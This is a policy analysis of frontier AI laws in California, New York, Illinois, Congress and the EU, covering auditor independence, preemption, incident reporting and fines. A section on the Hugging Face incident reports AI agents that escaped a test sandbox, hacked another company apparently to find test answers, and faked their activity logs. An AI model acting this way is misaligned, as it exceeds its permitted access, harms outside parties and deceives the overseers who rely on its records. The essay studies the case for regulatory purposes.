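| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The same ban, and records kept for ten years |
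| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | Independence standards; suspension for conflicts of interest |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, from licensed IVOs if it is "very large" | Federal independence standards; reports go straight to government |
| California AB 1 (bill) | The state | The developer can't choose or drop its evaluator |
| Weil's proposal | The developer's insurer | The insurer pays for covered harm |

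A developer that chooses its verifier would typically also pay it. Bans on owning shares in the developer are worthwhile, but they don't remove the verifier's financial interest in having its contract renewed.

Ohio's bill would also make a lenient verdict more valuable to developers. According to CSIS, a victim could defeat the presumption in a verified developer's favor only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lying to the IVO or hiding risks discovered later. If the developer told the truth and the IVO was too lenient, the presumption would stand.

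The FRONTIER Act has a better safeguard. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that an IVO would send its assessment to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, every six months. The developer could not bury a bad report, but it could hire a different IVO for the next one. King expects competition to reward excellent verifiers, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. That gives developers reason to choose a quick, cheap verifier, but they have much less reason to choose a strict one. Companies in the bill's "large" tier would need only an outside auditor, without an IVO license, to certify that they follow their own frameworks.

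A legislature could weaken the developer's influence without choosing every auditor itself. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends giving early access to a group of auditors the developer did not select. If the developer's own auditor found nothing and three others found the same serious flaw, the regulator would know to question the developer's auditor.

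An evaluator assigned by the state, as under AB 1, may try to please the state rather than the company. For example, a governor might want the evaluator to treat a large employer leniently. Drawing evaluators by lot from a list of qualified candidates, for fixed terms, would prevent both the company and the governor from choosing them, although the result would be fairly predictable if the list were short.

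Donations could replace fees from developers, but donors have interests too. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes frontier AI audits, has received money from Fathom, an AI insurance company, and current and former employees of frontier developers. If a public body collected a compulsory levy from developers and used it to pay evaluators fixed fees, evaluators would depend less on any one donor or client. The fees would have to cover the full cost of the work. In Gujarat, audits were priced so low that the price alone suggested many auditors weren't taking all their measurements.

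## How agreement on guardrails becomes law, or fails to

Rules about who hires and pays an auditor have no effect until a legislature passes them. Most Americans say they want binding AI rules, and several large developers now say so too. Since September 2025, three states have enacted frontier AI laws, but Congress has enacted none.

### How much people agree

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. When asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 68 percent chose "too little" and 8 percent chose "too much". Even among Republicans, 58 percent chose "too little".

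Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Eighty percent would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

People tend to support a sensible-sounding rule when nobody mentions a drawback. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, tried to correct for this by posing most questions as a choice between two options, with the strongest objection to each. Required review still beat voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, a smaller lead than Verasight's 89 to 11. Answers can also depend heavily on the alternative offered. Support for banning a local data center was 57 percent when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38 percent when the alternative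 came with safeguards.

People can want AI rules without trusting the government to write them. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May poll in which 77 percent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (Fox News) describes an earlier poll in which 63 percent of respondents lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

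Among developers, Microsoft wants mandatory government testing, and OpenAI has moved in the same direction. On September 15, 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require outside audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never backed a federal mandate of this kind. But the bill would also stop states from imposing new audit rules, so a developer could support it partly to avoid stricter ones. Many people seem to suspect such motives, since in Verasight's poll 43 percent thought the industry's proposed rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

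### What "guardrails" leaves open

A senator worried about bioweapons, a union worried about jobs and an OpenAI lobbyist could all say they favor guardrails, but they would have to settle at least four questions before anyone could draft a bill.

- **Which risks?** Frontier laws mostly cover catastrophes, while many voters care more about children, jobs or privacy. Even a law on catastrophes has to say how much risk is too much. The FRONTIER Act would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a mediocre one.
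- **Who tests?** The candidates include the developer's own auditor, a licensed verifier, an evaluator assigned by the state and a government agency.
- **Who is liable?** Lawmakers can make it easier or harder for victims to sue developers, and they also have to decide about auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.
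- **Which government?** Congress can add to state laws or displace them. Displacing them is called preemption.

Polls help least with the last question. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52 percent said the federal government, 15 percent said the states and 33 percent weren't sure. But someone who wants the federal government to lead may still want a state like California to be free to go further.

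### California's second attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29 and signed Wiener's SB 53 exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers that spend over $100 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of any model above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
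| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down promptly | No requirement |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

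SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care, which SB 53 lacks.

Opponents of SB 1047 included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, several Democrats in Congress and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption* traces today's alliances on AI policy to this fight, which gave the safety movement allies among lawmakers and united an unlikely but lasting group of opponents.

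Newsom then made Li one of the three leaders of his expert working group. The choice was shrewd because SB 1047's critics would find it harder to dismiss a bill based on the group's report.

Some AI companies were more favorable to SB 53 than they had been to SB 1047. Anthropic, which had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. Meta called the new bill a step in the right direction. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, but welcomed the law once Newsom had signed it. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress still objected. Wiener's bill had changed much more than his opponents' positions, and the companies mostly accepted a law without the parts they had fought. Their change of position is therefore weak evidence that they had come to favor strict rules.

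### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change in less time. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban, brought the text much closer to SB 53, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created an office to oversee developers. Illinois then copied most of California's duties and added yearly audits.

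JD Supra calls SB 53 a de facto standard-setter, and these two laws support that description. In California and New York, a strict proposal failed or was scaled back, a transparency law passed, and the later laws added a little to it.

Supporters of regulation in a state can accept a weak law because they can seek a stronger one the next year. California's AB 1 would bring back two provisions that were lost with SB 1047, outside checks and a power to stop a dangerous model. The Legislature could pass it without any other state's agreement.

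### Congress and preemption

Congress tried to block state AI laws before it had written a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, according to the legal foundation WLF (2026). Connecticut State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, said that blocking state laws without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice", according to *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025). Republican state lawmakers objected too, and Congress left preemption out of that year's defense bill.

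Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. An order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but it can't cancel a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that included outside audits of large developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Their main duties would become federal, and state attorneys general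 could help enforce them.

The draft's sponsors had argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Three of the draft's six backers were Democrats. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause, according to King. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

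Obernolte and Trahan followed up on July 23 with the FRONTIER Act, a much shorter bill. The first two rows below compare the preemption clauses, and the third is an inference from their wording.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers about disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, where these concern catastrophic risk |
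| Expiry of preemption | After three years | None |
| Effect on a state cap on AI research, like the one in California's SB 27 | Probably blocked | Probably allowed, since the cap is none of the three |
| House sponsors | Six | The same six |

The narrower clause won over some critics. King reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had thought the draft would do more harm than good, but he called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

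### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The bill has not become law and has little time left to do so. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction and its referral to two House committees on the same day. No committee vote appears to have followed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to start a recess, due to last until early November, before members passed AI safeguards.

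A new Congress opens on January 3, 2027. Any bill that the old one has not passed lapses then, including one a committee has already approved. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. Nobody formally introduced the June draft, so there is no bill to lapse.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Senior Democrats had earlier told Courier Newsroom that a national AI standard would be a first-year priority if they won the House. They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a Trump veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In September, Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

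### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of preemption point out that a test California requires before release will probably affect the model sold in Ohio too, although nobody in Ohio elected California's legislators. Like the software industry, they also worry about duplicate and contradictory state rules, which at worst could force a company to make separate products or leave a state. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, argues that such a patchwork proved costly, confusing and self-defeating for earlier digital technologies.

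A pathogen or a runaway AI agent can cross state lines, and federal officials have classified intelligence that states lack. One strong federal law could also protect people in the 47 states with no frontier AI law. The FRONTIER Act is tougher than SB 53 in some respects. For example, it would make developers report stolen model weights and losses of control even if nobody was hurt.

Opponents answer that this protection doesn't exist yet. In the US, only states have passed frontier AI laws, and preemption would take away their power to regulate frontier AI in exchange for a federal law that might be weak. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn today's minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. A federal law could instead set a minimum, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites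 the Clean Air Act as an example.

State regulation also protects the public if the federal government loses interest. If Congress had made the federal government solely responsible for frontier AI in 2025, the public would now depend on an agency with $10 million a year and no permanent director. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general bring some cases, but a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

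The patchwork is thinner than its critics suggest, at least for frontier safety, because New York and Illinois mostly copied California. It would become a more serious problem if California passed AB 1 and other states went in different directions. That makes the case for a national law stronger, but it doesn't justify every clause that would block the states. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would leave at least two gaps:

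1. **Timing.** Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. The limits on states have no such delay.
2. **Size.** The federal duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the limits on states protect anyone who builds an AI model. A developer whose model used 5 × 10²⁵ operations would owe nothing under the federal law, and California could not pass a new law making it undergo a catastrophic-risk audit.

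The second gap could grow as training methods improve. The Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. King, who supports the bill, also considers this a weakness. It isn't clear what would happen to SB 53, because the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new" obligations but doesn't define "new."

Congress could close both gaps by displacing a state rule only for developers that have a matching federal duty, and only once that duty has taken effect. Each developer would then always owe exactly one version of the audit, state or federal.

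### Why agreement stalls

Three common explanations for the lack of a federal law are that the parties disagree about details, that companies lobby against rules, and that nothing bad enough has happened yet.

Changing the details of proposals has changed people's positions, which suggests that the details are the obstacle. California enacted a law after legislators dropped audits and the duty of care. Critics of the Great American AI Act viewed its successor more favorably once the preemption clause was narrowed. A narrower Obernolte bill, which would write the federal AI standards office into law, cleared a House committee three weeks after the June draft appeared, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

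Preemption failed in the budget bill and the defense bill, and it drew the fiercest objections to the June draft. It also divides people within each party. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, calls it the Republicans' biggest internal dispute on technology, since Republican states are writing their own rules. Democrats are unlikely to accept broad preemption without strong federal protections in areas such as privacy and civil rights, according to Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*. Each added protection gives other legislators a reason to vote against the bill.

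Preemption also makes every other detail harder to settle. New York's legislators could accept smaller fines knowing they might raise them later. A member of Congress who accepts a weak audit clause together with preemption accepts that clause for every state, perhaps for decades. The Institute for Law & AI warned during the fight over the defense bill that a deal broadly acceptable to industry and the other interest groups might not be feasible.

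Lobbying influences what these laws contain. Developers and investors fought SB 1047, and the measures they disliked most are missing from SB 53. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, gives legislators another reason to be cautious. But lobbying doesn't explain the federal record very well, because many of the same companies wanted preemption and have repeatedly failed to get it. Industry money seems better at weakening or blocking bills than at passing them. Some lobbying is private, so the public record probably understates its effect.

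The lack of a disaster explains the absence of a federal law less well than it did a year ago. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. When Representative Erin Houchin helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, she cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment "just this week," according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). More incidents followed, which led to an order and new bills in California and serious negotiations in the Senate, but no federal law. The three state legislatures had all passed their laws before the attack on Hugging Face.

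A worse AI incident might still end a legislative stalemate. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress passed a drug-safety law that had been stalled since 1933. No AI incident so far has had such a visible death toll. The comparison also suggests that it helps to have a decent bill ready beforehand.

The record suggests that the main obstacle is disagreement over details, especially preemption. The evidence isn't conclusive, partly because only a few percent of bills become law in any Congress, and the FRONTIER Act had little time before the election. It also gained no new sponsors in July, even though its critics liked it better. The new Congress could provide a clearer test. If members reintroduce the bill with the preemption gaps closed and it still can't get a committee vote, lobbying would become a more plausible explanation. If it passes both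 chambers and Trump vetoes it, the president will have been the main obstacle.

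## What makes an AI safety law enforceable

Even if a legislature agrees on a frontier AI law, the law may be unenforceable. If it says only that "developers must manage the risks of their models," a company could hold one meeting about risk and claim it had complied. An official who disagreed would have to persuade a court that one meeting wasn't enough, and the law would give the court no standard for deciding.

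### Seven parts of an enforceable rule

This invented sentence makes one piece of "manage risk" checkable:

> From July 1, 2027, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must tell the state's AI office within 72 hours of learning that one of its models has entered another organization's computers without permission. It must also give the office the related records on request. A developer that fails to do either must pay up to 1 percent of its annual revenue.

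| Part | In the sample sentence | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A covered party | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Each company argues that the rule applies to somebody else |
| A specific duty | Tell the office within 72 hours | Nobody can say when a company has broken the rule |
| A trigger | Learning that a model has entered another organization's computers without permission | The company decides which events are serious enough |
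| A right to information | Records on request | The office has to believe what the company tells it |
| An enforcer with staff | The state's AI office | Reports pile up unread |
| A penalty that matters | Up to 1 percent of annual revenue | Breaking the rule costs less than following it |
| A start date | July 1, 2027 | Companies dispute whether the duty has begun |

The sentence can name an office, but that office also needs a budget to hire staff. The sentence also covers very little, since a developer could report every break-in on time and still release a model that helps people make pathogens. Legislators would need a similar sentence for each thing they want done, and perhaps a general duty of care to cover dangers that nobody thought to list.

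### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

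The public learned about it in stages:

- **July 16.** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. It had detected and stopped the attack on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.
- **July 21.** OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that it had not released.
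- **August 26.** OpenAI published a technical report. It conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR and Redwood Research published a separate review.

So the victim spoke first, and OpenAI voluntarily disclosed most of what became public afterward. It also told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

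Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine when OpenAI knew what it knew, or whether it acted properly on that knowledge. These limits matter for enforcement because SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and nobody can tell whether a developer met that deadline without knowing the discovery date.

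### Whether SB 53 required a report

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of those at Hugging Face. The fourth requires no harm but has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each one uncertain.

1. **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** In July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that they had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is fairly good evidence of deception.
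2. **It did so outside an evaluation designed to produce that behavior.** KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI, so this condition probably holds.
3. **The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight and evade their developer's control, and the act lists both kinds of conduct. But OpenAI could say that the attack came nowhere near the casualties or damage that the act treats as catastrophic. A prosecutor could reply that agents able to break into one company might break into a hospital next.

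Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office added that the law was never supposed to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That aim is reasonable, but an attack on an outside company by a developer's own agents is not a routine incident.

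Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of AB 1, says only that this is "unclear", which seems more accurate. Snow spoke before METR published its finding about the logs, and reasonable people can disagree about whether the third condition is met. The developer makes that judgment first, and if it decides that the law doesn't apply, the state may never hear about the incident. This is why Bauer-Kahan objects to relying on voluntary reports.

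The gap was partly deliberate. Late in 2025, legislators narrowed some of SB 53's incident categories to events that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York and Illinois then adopted the same incident definition, so their laws share the gap. The yearly review of SB 53's definitions doesn't cover the incident definition.

Even a compulsory report would have given the state very little information. Under the text archived by AGORA, the company has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to explain how long it took to notice the incident or whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers so that they can ask about such details. Members of the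 public, including a victim such as Hugging Face, can also report an incident to the state, but the office is free to ignore their reports.

### SB 53's first year

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted, roughly correctly, that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to check compliance.

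In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. He subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in mid-November. His office's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

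In its suit, California calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably harms the public, and California could have brought it without SB 53. General law can therefore cover some of what a narrow AI statute misses, but it is slow and unpredictable. Attorney General Bonta filed about four months after the attack, and a court still has to decide whether a doctrine that judges developed for blocked roads and foul smells applies to an escaped AI agent.

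Anyone can look online for a document that SB 53 requires, so violations of that requirement are easier to check than violations of the reporting duty, which depends on what a company knew and how dangerous an event was. In September, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments that it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No company appears to have been fined under SB 53 so far.

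Officials may not know how widely developers follow the law. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. That month, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### The EU's duties and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them, which is a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Article 55 requires the companies that provide these models to do four things:

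- test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", in the wording quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*
- keep the models and the computers they run on secure.

By themselves, some of the EU AI Act's duties are nearly as vague as "manage risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, turns them into specific steps. For example, a company must make a first report within five days if its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within 15 days if it is involved in serious harm to someone's health. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually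 Have?*. A company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it meets the act's duties.

Unlike SB 53, the code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, though the company chooses the evaluator. The requirement has two exceptions. One is for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. The other is for a company that searches early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and can't find anyone qualified. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot while good evaluators are scarce.

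The Hugging Face incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. Future incidents may not be reportable. The act's definition of a "serious incident", quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. This is broader than California's list, but it still mostly covers harm that has already happened. The act also regulates models on the EU market, so an accident involving only an unreleased model could be harder to cover.

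### The AI Office's powers and what it has done

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The office can now demand documents, interview a company's employees, get access to models to evaluate them, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

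The AI Office moved to formal requests fairly quickly. On August 24 it sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, and it asked those whose models carry systemic risk additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11 a spokesman for the European Commission, which the office is part of, said that AI companies had to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

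According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. There is no sign yet of a fine or a recall, but four months is not long for a regulator to investigate a new kind of incident.

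Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with the answers. The unit with these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, The Next Web reported, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results, which would take specialists as well as legal powers.

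The EU's later simplification package, the AI Omnibus, did not change this timetable, and the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still began on August 2. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the package postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI and added a ban, from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent.

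| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered party | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on large ones | Providers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duty | Write a safety framework and follow it | Test models, reduce systemic risks, keep models secure |
| Incident trigger | Mostly death or injury, plus some dangerous deception | Several kinds of serious harm |
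| Right to information | Reports from the developer; a subpoena if the Attorney General investigates | Documents, access to models and interviews |
| Enforcer | The Attorney General | The AI Office |
| Start date | January 2026 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

The EU law looks easier to enforce in most rows. The biggest difference is probably in the right to information, because the AI Office can ask to examine a model without waiting for an incident.

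### What the fines would cost

SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximums work out like this:

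| | SB 53, one violation | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $600 million |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.005 percent | 3 percent |
| Time the company takes to earn it | About 26 minutes | About 11 days |

Suppose this developer expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a year, and finishing a required risk assessment would delay the release by a week. The delay would cost about $19 million in revenue, so the company would make more money by skipping the assessment even if it were certain to pay SB 53's maximum fine. Under the EU's maximum, a 4 percent chance of being fined would be enough to make skipping it more expensive than the delay, because 4 percent of $600 million is $24 million.

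Both amounts are maximum fines, and regulators rarely start with the maximum. California could fine a developer for several violations, but it would take 600 at $1 million each to match the EU's maximum. A state lawsuit also brings bad publicity and demands for internal documents, which a company may fear more than a $1 million fine. But a developer can earn that amount back in half an hour, so the fine alone can't deter it much.

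The EU's fixed amount of €15 million is more than 3 percent of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up that earns €100 million could face a fine of 15 percent of its turnover. A fine that large is a serious threat to a company whose models may be less dangerous than those of its larger rivals.

### Whether early rules freeze poor practice

A remaining objection is that it is too early for detailed duties. Laws are hard to change, so one that requires today's best practice may force companies to keep following it after better methods appear. Suppose a 2025 law had required developers to concentrate their safety tests on the final version of a model, just before release. That was common practice and would have been easy to enforce. But the law would have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test, and it might have drawn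 safety staff away from where the danger was.

*Trust but Verify*, the follow-up to California's expert report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. It argues that laws like SB 53 address this dilemma by producing evidence for better rules, because legislators can learn from companies' disclosures which methods work.

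This is a good reply for reporting duties, because a mistake in a reporting duty does little harm. If a state asks for too many reports, its staff waste some time on trivial ones. But if it requires the wrong safety test, every developer may waste months on it, and the public may feel safer than it should. The reply is therefore much weaker as a defense of detailed requirements for how developers must train or test their models.

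Enforcement also depends on officials receiving incident reports. SB 53 did not clearly require one for the year's most informative incident, so in that case the law produced less evidence than OpenAI's voluntary disclosures did. Arnold and Llerena criticize the law for requiring a report only after a developer has established that an incident involved deception and raised catastrophic risk, because officials need the report to find out whether either is true. They propose broader triggers, such as unexpected behavior that reveals a dangerous capability or a security failure. To limit the burden, they suggest a short notice first and details later, regular reports for less urgent events, and letting an agency change the list of triggers as it learns which events matter.

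They also warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule requires those assessments to be thorough, it has an incentive to look less carefully so that it finds less bad news. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a minimum testing requirement, which brings back a little of the detail that critics worry about.

### When a third party's finding has legal force

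An outsider's finding becomes enforceable only when a law attaches a consequence to it. The Midas Project can report that a document is missing, and METR can report that agents faked their logs, but neither can make OpenAI act.

Josephine Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's law doesn't require outside assessors to share their results with regulators. A confidentiality agreement could therefore keep a bad result from the only people with the power to act on it. She would forbid agreements that keep results from regulators.

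A legislature could attach several kinds of consequence, from mild to severe:

1. The auditor must send the finding to a regulator.
2. The developer must fix the fault by a deadline or explain in writing why it disagrees.
3. The regulator can open an investigation or order a test on the strength of the finding.
4. The developer can't release the model, or use it internally, until the regulator accepts that it has fixed the fault.

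Illinois will do the first of these from 2028, when its Attorney General can read the full audits. The EU has a version of the third. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the office may then investigate. The office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts use the office's right of access, so they don't need the developer's permission.

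When an audit can have heavier consequences, the developer has more reason to pressure the auditor, so it matters more who chooses and pays the auditor. Mistakes also become more costly. If a single auditor's report could automatically stop a release, one careless test might cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. It seems better for the auditor to establish the facts and for a public official to decide what to do about them, with the developer having a right to appeal to a court.
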